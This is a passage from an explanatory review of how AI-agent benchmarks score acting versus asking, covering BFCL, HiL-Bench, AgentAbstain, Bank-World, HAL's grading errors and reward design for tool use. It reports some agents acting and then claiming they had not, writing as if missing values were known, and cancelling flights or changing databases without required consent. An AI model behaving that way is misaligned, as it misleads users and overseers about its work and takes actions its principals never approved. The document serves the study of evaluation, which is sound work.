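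For each of the remaining 223 pairs, they recorded whether the agent tried to change the simulated world on the relevant turn, for example by placing an order, moving a file or starting a car. Looking up a price doesn't count. A purchase that the sandbox rejects does count, because the agent still decided to buy. The score is the balanced accuracy:

½ × (share of complete requests on which the agent acts + share of incomplete requests on which it holds back)

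An agent that always acts scores (100 + 0)/2 = 50, one that always asks scores (0 + 100)/2 = 50, and one that acts on a random 70% of turns scores (70 + 30)/2 = 50. To score above 50, an agent has to behave differently when information is missing. The score can be calculated without a model judge.

| Model | Official score on the incomplete items (%) | Acts when complete (%) | Holds back when incomplete (%) | Balanced accuracy (%) |
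|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4 | 32.7 | 83.4 | 78.0 | 80.7 |
| gemma-4-31B-it | 50.7 | 97.8 | 59.2 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 47.1 | 89.7 | 66.8 | 78.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 52.5 | 91.5 | 63.2 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58.7 | 97.8 | 56.5 | 77.1 |
| deepseek-v4-flash | 52.0 | 92.4 | 59.2 | 75.8 |
| gemma-4-E4B-it | 22.9 | 83.4 | 52.0 | 67.7 |

The model with the best balanced accuracy, gpt-5.4, ranks sixth of seven on the official score for the same items. The official leader, Qwen3.6-27B, ranks fifth on balanced accuracy. However, gpt-5.4's lead on balanced accuracy is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval is 77.3 to 84.1, and it came first in 77.8% of the random resamples that Liu and Han drew from the data. The next five models are within 2.7 points of one another. When Liu and Han also dropped 27 pairs in which part of the incomplete request could still go ahead, gpt-5.4 and Qwen3.8-Max tied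 at 82.1. The data more reliably show that gpt-5.4 is in or near the leading group on balanced accuracy but 26 points behind Qwen3.6-27B on the official score.

An agent that doesn't act could be silent or confused, so Liu and Han had a language model read the replies. It judged that in 86.5% of them the agent asked for the missing information or reported that the function was unavailable. In about 5%, the agent wrote as if the work were done or the missing value were known.

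Balanced accuracy also depends on a judgement about what counts as good behaviour. gpt-5.4 made no change on 37 of the 223 complete requests, and all 37 count as errors. In some of these cases, it stated the price of a purchase and asked for approval. The company policy in τ-bench requires that kind of confirmation. BFCL has no such policy and its user can't give approval, so asking lowers both the agent's official score and its balanced accuracy.

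### Two prompts that separate the score from the decision

To test what affects the official score, Liu and Han ran the same items with and without a short extra instruction. They told gpt-5.4 to act as soon as it had enough information and not to ask follow-up questions or refuse. They told gemma-4-31B-it, an open Google model, to ask before changing anything if a value or function was missing or the request was ambiguous.

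| Measure (%) | gpt-5.4, told to act | gemma-4-31B-it, told to ask first |
|---|---|---|
| Acts when complete | 83.4 → 97.8 | 97.8 → 95.1 |
| Holds back when incomplete | 78.0 → 65.9 | 59.2 → 70.9 |
| Balanced accuracy | 80.7 → 81.8 | 78.5 → 83.0 |
| Official score, missing value | up 13.5 points | up 0.5 points |
| Official score, missing function | up 16.0 points | down 5.0 points |
| Official score, base items | 39.2 → 62.7 | 65.0 → 58.5 |
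| Official score, long_context items | not run | 39.0 → 33.0 |

The instruction to act made gpt-5.4 act more often on both complete and incomplete requests. On the items with a missing value, the share of incomplete turns on which it tried to change something doubled, from 11.4% to 22.8%. Its balanced accuracy therefore barely changed (+1.1 points, 95% confidence interval −2.5 to +4.8), although its official score rose sharply.

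Gemma's balanced accuracy rose by 4.5 points (interval 1.8 to 7.1) with the instruction to ask first. Its official score hardly changed on the items with a missing value and fell in the other three categories. The fall on items with a missing function could be due to chance (p = 0.053), but the falls on the two complete categories were statistically significant.

The evidence that BFCL rewards agents for guessing is weak. The official score of gpt-5.4 rose most on base items, where nothing was missing. Liu and Han examined all 83 items that changed from fail to pass, and read ten line by line. None of those ten passed because the agent guessed the missing value. In about 55% of the 83, the agent had previously asked a question, received the information and then stopped making calls on a later turn, but with the instruction it kept making calls. A real customer would also want that, so part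 of the gain is deserved. A more doubtful improvement came in a few other cases, where the agent became willing to use a password that the user had pasted into the conversation.

The instruction told gpt-5.4 not to ask, not to refuse and to carry on, and Liu and Han acknowledge that they can't say which of these raised the score. Each instruction also went to only one model, so the experiment doesn't show how gemma would respond to pressure to act. Each model attempted each item only once per condition, so the confidence intervals reflect the choice of items but not variation between repeated runs.

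The two gemma models received BFCL's default system prompt, which includes an instruction to point out missing values, while the other five models had no system prompt. Some of the differences between models in the first table may therefore come from the prompt.

### Whether the fault lies in the scoring or the models

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration is the Bottleneck*, independently noticed the same skipped turn but focused on the models. By calibration they mean choosing the right kind of action for the situation, whether that is calling a tool, asking, refusing or seeking confirmation. They tested 26 models on the four BFCL categories and compared the official accuracy in each category with Gold Action Recall, their name for the share of episodes in which the model took the right kind of action on at least one turn. The right action is asking when a value is missing and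 refusing when a function is missing.

Several models have much higher accuracy than recall, which would be impossible if a pass required the right kind of action. On items with a missing value, xLAM-2-70b, which was trained specially for calling tools, had an accuracy of 74.5% and a recall of 8.5%. At least 66% of its episodes on these items must therefore have passed without a recognisable question. This model also had the highest overall score of the 26.

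A model's size mattered less than its family. Qwen3-8B asked in 84.0% of the episodes with a missing value, while Hammer-2.1-7B, a similar-sized model specialised in tool calling, asked in 0.5%. Among Qwen3 models from 4 to 32 billion parameters, recall varied by only 5.5 points while accuracy rose by 14.5. The scorer was the same for every model, so it alone can't explain these differences. Zhao and colleagues attribute them to how developers train each family, but say they can't identify which stage of training is responsible.

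They also argue that the models can ask questions but judge poorly when to ask. Their evidence is that every model family produced each kind of action in at least ten episodes. This shows that a model can write a question, but not that it can recognise when one is needed. The Gemma experiment is better evidence of a habit, because adding one instruction improved the same model's decisions.

Gold Action Recall does not penalise asking too much. An agent that asked a question in every episode would get 100% on the items with a missing value. Recall also counts a question on any turn, even if the agent has already acted on a guess. When Zhao and colleagues counted only questions asked on the turn with the missing information, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 84.0% to 66.0%, though the divide between specialised and general models remained. The matched pairs avoid both problems but cover only seven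 models and exclude turns where the agent only looks something up.

In one of Zhao and colleagues' interventions on BFCL, software removed suspect tool calls on the turn with missing information and substituted a fixed message saying that the agent could not proceed. Official accuracy rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 13 points, and stayed the same in the other. The scorer gives no credit for holding back, but an agent can score higher by avoiding a call that would have damaged the simulated world.

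A different intervention withdrew the first suspect call wherever it occurred and asked the model to try again without calling a tool. Accuracy fell in 11 of 12 comparisons, and many of the retries happened on turns where the agent did need to call a tool. Neither intervention would work in a real service, because both relied on the benchmark's labels to identify when information was missing.

Together, the two studies indicate that BFCL's scoring lets models pass without asking and penalises repeated questions, and that models differ greatly in how often they ask. Neither study shows that the scoring caused this behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to train copies of one model with and without credit for the skipped turn.

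The absolute scores also call for caution. Zhao and colleagues report an overall score of 51.6% for gpt-5.4 on the four categories, while Liu and Han report 34.0%. Neither study explains this 17.6-point gap, which is larger than the gain that the instruction to act produced in either category with missing information.

Like BFCL, τ²-bench gives no credit for caution. As in the original τ-bench, an agent can pass without getting the consent that the policy requires before it changes the database. Zhao and colleagues used a model to judge whether the agent had obtained consent before each change. Qwen3-14B made 66 changes in the airline tasks. It obtained consent for 28.8% of them, but 36.4% of the 66 were in episodes that passed, so at least five unapproved changes were in passing episodes. On the same tasks, gpt-5 obtained consent for 98.1% of its changes, which shows that a model can have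 this habit even though the benchmark doesn't reward it.

### HiL-Bench and the price of a question

Some newer benchmarks score the agent's questions directly. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) adds three to five "blockers" to each of 300 coding and database tasks. These are pieces of information that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. For example, an agent might have to find the number of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database without being told how quick a stop must be.

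The agent can call a tool named ask_human, which sends its question to another language model. That model supplies the missing information if the question matches a recorded blocker and otherwise replies "irrelevant question". Many blockers become apparent only after the agent starts work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the task but not explore the database, the share of blockers it asked about fell from 61% to 11%.

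Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that models could solve no more than 5% of the time without asking. In the terms of the earlier calculation, p is close to zero and a is high, so even an ordinary success score rewards asking. A second measure, Ask-F1, discourages needless questions. Precision is the share of questions that match a blocker, and recall is the share of blockers that the agent asks about:

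Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which match different blockers. Its recall is 80% and its precision is 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. An agent that finds the same four blockers with five questions has a precision and an Ask-F1 of 80%.

In the original tests, each model had three attempts at a task and passed if any attempt succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information at the start, but 39.3% when it had to ask. On the coding tasks, its pass rate fell from 69.1% to 9.4%. The pass rate for gpt-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3% on the database tasks and from 67.3% to 1.3% on the coding tasks.

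Trinh and colleagues take these drops as evidence of poor judgement, since the same models can do the work when fully informed. Because an agent must find every blocker, a moderate weakness in asking can produce a very low pass rate. If an agent has a 61% chance of finding each of four blockers, and the chances are independent, it finds all four in about 14% of attempts. It has about a 36% chance of finding all four in at least one of three attempts, which is close to the result for Claude Opus 4.6 on the database tasks.

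Newer models score much higher than older ones on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard. As of 5 December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33, while Claude Opus 4.6 has 38.33 and GPT 5.4 has 9.67. These scores aren't directly comparable with those in the original study, because the leaderboard doesn't show whether they are pass rates or Ask-F1 scores, and the text beside it still gives the best pass rate as 24%.

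A high score on HiL-Bench doesn't show that an agent can tell when it doesn't need to ask the user anything. The instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available, and every task contains blockers, so an agent that always assumed something was missing would be right every time. Ask-F1 penalises questions that miss the blockers, but it also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the task's author did not record the gap it asks about.

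Developers need to set the reward for asking equally carefully when they use it in training. Trinh and colleagues trained a model with +0.3 for a question that matched a new blocker and −0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. A question therefore earns a positive reward on average if its chance of matching exceeds 25%, since 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.1 × 0.75. That threshold may suit a benchmark in which every task has several gaps, but it could encourage three wasted questions for every useful one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect in question answering, where the size of the reward for abstaining controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers.

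### Testing restraint as well as action

*AgentAbstain* includes the complete tasks that HiL-Bench lacks. Each of its 263 pairs has one task that the agent should carry out and a nearly identical one on which it should refuse or ask for clarification. The reason to stop may be a missing detail, conflicting evidence, a failed tool or a risk that emerges partway through. For tasks that involve changing something, the benchmark checks both whether the agent made the change and whether a model judge classifies its final message as a refusal or a request for clarification. For tasks that only ask for information, it uses only the judge's classification.

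The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores 0, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average. Because both tasks must be right, paired accuracy is lower than balanced accuracy for the same skill. An agent that is right 80% of the time on each kind of task has a balanced accuracy of 80%, but if its errors are independent, its paired accuracy is 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%.

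| Measure | Agent that always acts | Agent that always asks |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL official score | Depends on the other turns | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy on the BFCL pairs | 50 | 50 |
| *AgentAbstain* paired accuracy | 0 | 0 |
| HiL-Bench Ask-F1 | 0 | Depends on how many questions match blockers |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest paired accuracy of the 17 models, at 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 was almost level at 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those on which it should have stopped, while the figures for Claude were 76.5% and 79.0%. Publishing both rates shows this difference, which the combined score hides. The tests date from around May 2026 and don't include the models that now lead HiL-Bench, so 59.5% is not a good guide to the best current performance.

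On average, the models were right on 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out and 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. Among the reasons to stop, conflicting evidence was the hardest to recognise, with an average paired accuracy of 28%, and a lack of suitable tools was the easiest, at 67%. In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent acted and then said it had not. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking contradicted each other, which a judge that read only the final message could mistake for good behaviour.

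The timing of the decision matters because an agent may ask the same question before or after cancelling a flight, and if it asks afterwards, the customer has already lost the seat. Luo and colleagues measure this timing in *Agentic abstention* (2026), which *AgentAbstain* describes as concurrent work. They altered tasks from existing web, command-line and question-answering benchmarks so that some became impossible, either because the instructions were inadequate or the environment lacked something the agent needed. They then measured whether agents stopped and how soon.

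## Why the same recorded runs can receive different scores

Changing the scoring formula, the judge or the grading software can change the score of an episode that is already over. Rescoring recorded episodes shows how large these effects are.

### Partial credit and full passes

In *Bank-World*, Rupawalla (2026) tested four models on 50 tasks at two simulated banks. In half of the tasks, a simulated manager answers questions, approves payments and sometimes changes the instructions. Each model attempted each task eight times. Each attempt receives a reward between 0 and 1 based on how many requirements it meets, but failing a mandatory requirement sets the reward to 0. Mean reward therefore includes partial credit, while the full-pass rate counts only attempts with a reward of 1.

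These are the results for the 25 tasks that involve the manager:

| Model | Attempts with zero / partial / full reward | Mean reward | Full-pass rate | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91 / 21 / 88 | 0.538 | 44.0% | 18 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 96 / 31 / 73 | 0.510 | 36.5% | 19 | 1 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 112 / 3 / 85 | 0.439 | 42.5% | 14 | 5 |
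| Grok 4.7 | 114 / 13 / 73 | 0.426 | 36.5% | 22 | 0 |

Gemini has a higher mean reward than Sol but fewer full passes. The published figures imply that Gemini's 31 partly successful attempts earned about 0.94 each, so they met nearly all the requirements. A bank might value those attempts if its staff finish the agent's work, but it would care more about full passes if it leaves the agent unattended.

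Scores also depend on which model judges the attempts. Sol graded the attempts in the table, alongside automatic checks, and Opus had the highest mean reward. When Opus graded the same attempts, Gemini led with a mean reward of 0.571 to Opus's 0.566. The two judges agreed on 96.4% of the criteria that needed a model's judgement, but one disagreement about a mandatory requirement can move an attempt from nearly full marks to zero. Opus had the most full passes under both judges.

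Neither ranking of the models is reliable. Rupawalla resampled the tasks to estimate the uncertainty and found the differences between models on these 25 tasks inconclusive. A lead of 0.005 is much smaller than the width of Gemini's 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.387 to 0.631 under the first judge.

### Success at least once and success every time

Researchers who run each task several times also have to choose how to combine the attempts. If an agent passes c of n attempts at a task, the usual estimates are

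pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(c, k) is 0 if c is smaller than k. The first gives the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain at least one success, and the second the share in which every attempt succeeds. Researchers then average over tasks. With k = 1, both equal the ordinary pass rate.

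Suppose two agents attempt each of two tasks eight times. The steady agent passes the first task every time and never passes the second. The erratic agent passes each task three times.

| Measure | Steady agent (8 and 0 passes) | Erratic agent (3 and 3 passes) |
|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 37.5% |
| pass@2 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 50% | 1 − 10/28 = 64% |
| pass^2 | (1 + 0) / 2 = 50% | 3/28 = 11% |

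The erratic agent scores higher on pass@2 and the steady agent scores higher on pass^2, on the same attempts. The ranking of Grok and Sol in Bank-World reverses in the same way. Grok's pass@8 is 88% and Sol's is 56%, but Grok's pass^8 is 0% and Sol's is 20%.

Whether pass@k or pass^k is the better measure depends on what happens to failed attempts. A programmer with good tests can run an agent several times and keep the patch that works, so pass@k is informative. An airline can't run a customer's cancellation eight times and keep the best result, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. A report of either score has to state k, because pass@k rises and pass^k falls as k grows. Using pass^k to predict new attempts assumes that the attempts are independent and that the agent's configuration stays the same.

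*DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal on industrial quality-control projects, where an agent has to check whether its data are sound before analysing them further. On the 48 tasks where every check permits the agent to continue, GLM-5.3-Flash made all the right decisions in at least one of three attempts on 54% of tasks, compared with 42% for GPT-6-Astra. But when all three attempts had to be right, Astra led by 35% to 31%.

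### When the formula makes little difference

DMAIC-Bench combines several measures into one reward:

R = H × (1 − U) × I

H is the harmonic mean of four numbers between 0 and 1: the share of required analyses that the agent ran, a measure that falls when it runs unnecessary analyses, its numerical accuracy, and the share of its decisions about what to do next that were correct. U is a penalty for misusing statistical methods. I is 0 if the agent obtains data it should not have, and 1 otherwise.

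In one project, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye, and the agent has to determine whether their judgements are reliable. Astra correctly calculated that they were not and reported this, but analysed the production records anyway. Its four component scores were 1, 0.333, 1 and 0.5, with no penalties. The harmonic mean is 4 / (1 + 3 + 1 + 2) = 0.571. An ordinary average would have given 0.708, and taking the lowest component would have given 0.333.

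Although the formula changes individual scores this much, it barely affects the ranking of the 13 agents. Peng and colleagues recalculated the rewards with 11 alternative formulas. Ten of them left the same three agents at the top and had a rank correlation with the original order of at least 0.98. The measure is Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the number of places an agent moves and n is the number of agents. With 13 agents, swapping two neighbours lowers it from 1 to 0.995, so 0.98 allows for only a few small moves. The eleventh formula counts only the decisions about what to do next. Its correlation was 0.90, and one of the top three dropped out.

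The ranking is stable partly because the ten formulas recombine nearly the same information. Removing I has no effect, since no agent obtained forbidden data. The misuse penalty applied in only 19% of trials and averaged 0.023. The test is good evidence that the type of average matters little here, but it can't show whether the components measure the right things.

Changing what counts as an error had a much larger effect. The automatic scorer penalises an agent for running a forbidden analysis, even if its report warns readers not to rely on the result. Experts instead judged the conclusions in a sample of the same reports. When the agent should have stopped or changed course, its decisions were scored correct 17% of the time under the scorer's rule and 50% under the experts'. When it should have continued, the figures were 90% and 75%. The gap between the two kinds of decision shrank from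 73 percentage points to 25.

### Reporting rules that reverse a ranking

In *Rollout Cards*, Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) regraded public archives of model outputs, changing only the scoring rule.

| Benchmark | What changed | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (short programs) | The software that extracts and tests the answer | 0.6 |
| GPQA (science questions) | How the software extracts the answer | 1.0 |
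| BrowseComp (web research) | Which of four graders compares the answers | 4.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3, in the gap between two agents |
| τ-bench | Whether the grader compares final databases or tool calls | 16.9 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning competitions) | Whether success means beating the median or winning gold | 20.9 |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swap ranks on τ-bench when the grader compares tool calls with the reference instead of comparing final databases. Only the database comparison gives credit to a run that reaches the right result through tool calls that differ from the reference.

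The effect on MLE-Bench is larger but less troubling. The same submissions score 34.2% if success means beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it means winning a gold medal. These scores should differ because the standards differ, and the difference misleads readers only if a report doesn't state which definition it used.

Scores also depend on how missing results are counted, which is easy to overlook. An agent that solves 40 of 100 tasks and crashes on ten others scores 40% if crashes count as failures and 44% if they are excluded. On SWE-bench Verified, the scaffold SWE-agent submitted no patch for 50 of 500 tasks, while another scaffold, Agentless, submitted none for four. Agentless leads by 15.6 points if missing patches count as failures and by 13.3 points if they are excluded.

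Masters and colleagues also inspected 50 widely used repositories of evaluation and training code. None reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. FastChat, for example, assigns −1 when it can't read a model judge's rating, then leaves that item out of the average. They found 37 cases in which different conventions led to different success rates, costs or times. Only five of these involve exactly the same output or submission, so the regraded archives are better evidence of the effect of the rule alone.

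Stronger tests can also reorder a leaderboard. *SWE-ABS* (2026) rescored 30 agents on SWE-bench Verified with additional tests designed to catch wrong patches. The rank correlation between the original and new orders was 0.79, which implies that agents typically moved five or six places. With UTBoost's added tests, the correlation was 0.98, which implies a typical move of less than two places. A low correlation shows that the order depends on the tests, but deciding which order is better requires checking that the new tests accept correct patches.

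### How HAL left half of one scaffold's episodes ungraded

Sometimes the scoring rule stays the same but the software fails to apply it. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with two scaffolds, the benchmark-specific Tool-Calling and the general-purpose Generalist. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution includes a lookup or a database change, Generalist's published accuracy was 13 points lower than Tool-Calling's.

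In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) traced the gap to how episodes end. τ-bench calculates a reward only when the agent calls a terminating tool, such as the one that transfers the customer to a human, or when the simulated customer sends a stop signal. Generalist works through the task in its own loop, sends the customer one closing message and exits. Unless Generalist has already transferred the customer, the episode is still open when it sends that message. The simulated customer usually doesn't reply with the stop signal, so the grader never runs and HAL records a reward of 0.

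The grader ran on 98% of Tool-Calling's episodes but only 51% of Generalist's. Without rerunning the agents, Liu replayed their recorded actions in the same version of τ-bench and scored them with the benchmark's own reward function. Generalist's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43, which tied it with Tool-Calling.

| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
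|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The tie is weaker evidence of ability than it looks, because most of Generalist's gain comes from tasks whose reference solution only reads the database, and an agent can pass many of those without changing the database. On tasks that require a change, its accuracy rose only from 0.28 to 0.33. That smaller gain is well supported, since the agent's own actions include the required change in all 23 of the ungraded episodes that passed on those tasks.

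After regrading, Generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, but it ties overall because it leads by about ten points for the other two. With 40 to 82 Generalist episodes per model, gaps of a few points mean little. The regrading removes the evidence that a general scaffold lowers scores by 13 points on this benchmark, but it does not settle how the two scaffolds compare for any particular model.

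Liu tested the replay method on episodes that HAL had graded. The method reproduced the recorded reward for 97% of Tool-Calling episodes and 84% of Generalist episodes. In nearly all the Generalist disagreements, the episode had originally passed but failed in the replay, so 0.43 is more likely to be too low than too high.

Many stored records list the grader's actions as if the agent had taken them. τ-bench's grader replays the reference actions in the agent's environment, which adds them to the list of actions taken, and HAL saved that list as the agent's record. The grader's actions appear in 68% of 2,334 airline records. In 58 records, the full reference solution appears even though the agent called no tools.

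Anyone who regrades these records has to remove the extra actions first. Among records whose reference has at least two ordinary actions, replaying the stored list gives the recorded reward 70% of the time, while replaying the cleaned list gives it 92% of the time. The cleaning is easy to get wrong. Liu's first audit checked for the grader's actions only at the end of each record, missed 73 Generalist episodes that had them in the middle, and needed a public correction.

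HAL also overstated the costs of 70 of 134 runs. Its software logged some model calls twice, once for an outer function and once for the inner function that contacted the provider, and then added both. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99. These errors distort any comparison of accuracy against cost.

Liu reported the three problems on 3 September 2026. HAL's maintainers reproduced all of them and added notes to the leaderboard dated 5 October. The airline page now describes the Generalist scores as a lower bound that readers should not compare directly with Tool-Calling's. As of 3 November, the archived numbers had not changed, and τ-bench's maintainers had not replied about the mixing of grader and agent actions.

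### Regrading old runs with new software

τ²-bench has a command for regrading saved trajectories, so that old and new results can use the same rules. Liu applied several versions of the grading software to public files from three of the benchmark's domains.

In banking, release 1.0.1 corrected the grading, so the same runs were measured better. The release notes included a warning to readers that scores from before and after the change were not comparable. No regraded pass became a failure, but the correction still reversed 4 of the 136 pairwise comparisons among 17 submissions and moved Gemini 3 Flash from ninth place to a tie for fifth.

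The airline changes were harder to notice. Release 1.0.0 altered the success criteria for 14 of the 50 tasks, and its notes listed the fixes without warning that old and new scores might not be comparable. Regrading four older files changed the results of 77 of 800 episodes, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Scores changed by −7 to +2.5 points, and GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking. A table that mixes old and regraded files would compare agents under different criteria.

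The telecom error came from the regrading command, not the criteria. In some telecom runs, known as solo runs, the agent operates the customer's phone itself. The command identifies these runs by one agent name. Four files used a closely related agent with a different name, so the command rebuilt the environment without the phone's tools, and every replayed action on the phone failed with a "not found" message.

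The command printed warnings but kept running. Scores in the four files fell by 0.59 to 0.82, in one case from 0.99 to 0.17. A similar file with the expected agent name kept its original score, which confirms that the unexpected names caused the drops. As of 3 November, a volunteer had submitted a fix but the maintainers had neither merged it nor replied to the report.

### Tool calls that the software could not read

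A score can also fail to reflect what the model wrote. When a developer runs an open model, a template specifies the format for tool calls, and a parser extracts the calls from the model's output. If the model uses a format that the parser doesn't recognise, the benchmark records that the agent did nothing.

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, Wang and Sang (2026) showed that changing the template and parser can change a model's score. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small coding model, first with the template and parser recommended for the wider Qwen2.5 family, then with a pair made for the coding model. The score rose from 0.00 to 0.96 on BFCL's simple Python tasks and from 0.00 to 0.19 on its multi-turn base tasks. With the first pair, the parser ignored a recognisable call in 166 of 200 initial responses, and the setup produced no error messages.

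The runs changed in this comparison because the new template changed the prompt, which meant the model had to generate new responses. Replacing only the template or only the parser recovered none of the 200 initial calls, while replacing both recovered 196.

To isolate the effect of measurement, Wang and Sang rescored the 100 original responses to the simple Python tasks. They extracted the calls with a program that had no access to the answers, then ran BFCL's official checker on them. Ninety-two responses passed, so the original text contained a correct call for most of the tasks on which the model had scored zero.

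The same test isn't possible with the multi-turn runs, because if the parser had recognised the first call, the tool would have returned a result and the model would have written something different next. The rise from 0.00 to 0.19 therefore reflects both better measurement and a real change in what the agent could do.

Making the calls readable doesn't ensure that the agent solves the task. On τ-bench's retail tasks, the same change increased the number of executed calls from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10 out of 115, a difference that could be due to chance. The seven tasks solved without any executed calls are about 6% of the total, the same share that Zhu and colleagues found an agent could pass by sending empty messages.

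Small differences in format can also look like a loss of skill. BFCL's scorer for calls written in JSON, a common data format, expects the label "name" before the function's name. *Attributing Structured-Output Gains in Function Calling* (2026) reports a case where added instructions led a model to write "function_name" instead. The standard scorer counted 48 items as worse than before. When the researchers standardised the label in the same outputs, 35 of the 48 were correct. The model had chosen the right function and arguments in those 35 calls, though the label would still be a problem for software that requires "name".

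### Checks to publish with a score

The software already had the numbers needed to reveal several of these errors. Liu recommends reporting the share of episodes that the grader reached. From "Accuracy 0.30, graded 51%", HAL's readers could have seen that only about half the episodes had been graded. That check wouldn't have caught the telecom error, because the software did grade those episodes. Liu also suggests that the regrading command stop with an error when too many replayed tool calls return a different result from the original.

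Maintainers can name the versions of the grading software and task data with each score. When they regrade old runs, they can also publish the results from before and after, as τ²-bench did for banking. Release 2.0.0 of τ²-bench also puts results from the 1.x releases on a separate leaderboard tab.

Stored trajectories need labels showing whether the agent, the simulated user or the grader produced each action. Liu also proposes keeping a list of known errors inside the dataset, since a note on a web page won't reach someone who has already downloaded the files.

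Wang and Sang propose counting how many tool calls the model writes, how many the parser accepts, how many the software executes and how many return a result. A sharp drop between two stages shows where to look for a fault. They also provide a 98-line program that sends a test request before an evaluation and checks that the expected call comes back. The program can detect a faulty setup but not its cause.

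Masters and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the full record of each run, the rule behind each reported score and a list of what that rule leaves out. For text-based tasks, this takes little storage. Their archive of 1,980 τ-bench runs takes up about 91 kilobytes per run. Publishing all this lets others score the same runs under a different rule, although researchers can still choose the most flattering rule for the scores they report.

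Publishing a benchmark's tasks and solutions can make it less useful, because developers may train on them. Rupawalla keeps Bank-World's environments, graders and full trajectories private for this reason. Outsiders therefore can't regrade its runs and have to rely on the scores and worked examples Rupawalla has published.

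## What agents learn when a whole episode gets one reward

The simplest way to train an agent on a score is to give each episode one number at the end. GRPO then reinforces everything the agent wrote in an attempt that scored above its group's average.

Suppose two attempts at the flight task in τ-bench succeed and a third fails. One successful agent looks up the reservation once, and the other looks it up twice. Both score 1, so training reinforces both attempts equally, including the needless lookup. Over many tasks, habits that tend to accompany success become more common, but a habit that doesn't affect success can become more or less common. Extra calls, repeated checks and late stopping can therefore become habits unless the reward or a limit on the episode discourages them.

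### One agent trained on recall, precision and F1

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASTRA*, tested what happens when the reward does or doesn't charge for tool calls. Their training tasks break down into smaller questions, each with a known answer that a tool can return. If a task has n questions and the agent solves s of them with c calls, the three rewards are

recall = s / n

precision = s / c

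F1 = 2s / (n + c)

F1 combines the other two by the same formula as Ask-F1 in HiL-Bench.

On a task with five questions, a thorough agent might solve all five with ten tool calls, while a brief one might solve two with two calls and stop.

| Attempt | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough (5 solved, 10 calls) | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Brief (2 solved, 2 calls) | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

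If GRPO compared only these two attempts, the higher-scoring one would receive +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. Training on recall or F1 would therefore reinforce the thorough attempt, and training on precision would reinforce the brief one.

The formulas also show when one more call is worth making. Suppose the brief agent considers a third call. Under recall, the call can't lower the reward, so any chance of solving another question justifies it. Under precision, it can't raise the reward, because precision is already 1. Under F1, it raises the expected reward if its chance of solving another question exceeds s / (n + c), which for this agent is 2/7, or about 29%.

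Tian and colleagues trained agents from the same starting model, with the same data and the same version of GRPO, and changed only the reward:

- **Recall.** The number of turns grew rapidly. The very long episodes destabilised training until it collapsed.
- **Precision.** The number of turns fell sharply as the agent learned to avoid calling tools. Training collapsed later in the run.
- **F1.** Episode length stayed steady and training remained stable.

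Only the reward changed, which is good evidence that it caused the differences in length. The collapses may also depend on the training method, because Tian and colleagues left out a common penalty for moving too far from the starting model. *BENCH2ROBUST* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used a different reward to train agents to cope with failing tools. Without the penalty, its training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations as the agents began repeating themselves.

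Rewarding F1 doesn't guarantee that the agent finishes the job. If the thorough agent had needed 13 calls, its F1 would have been 0.56, slightly below that of the agent that left three questions unsolved. The effect of F1 also depends on the tasks. Tian and colleagues normally added irrelevant tools to each task, and performance was worst when they left those tools out. An agent that is given only useful tools gets little practice at rejecting wrong ones.

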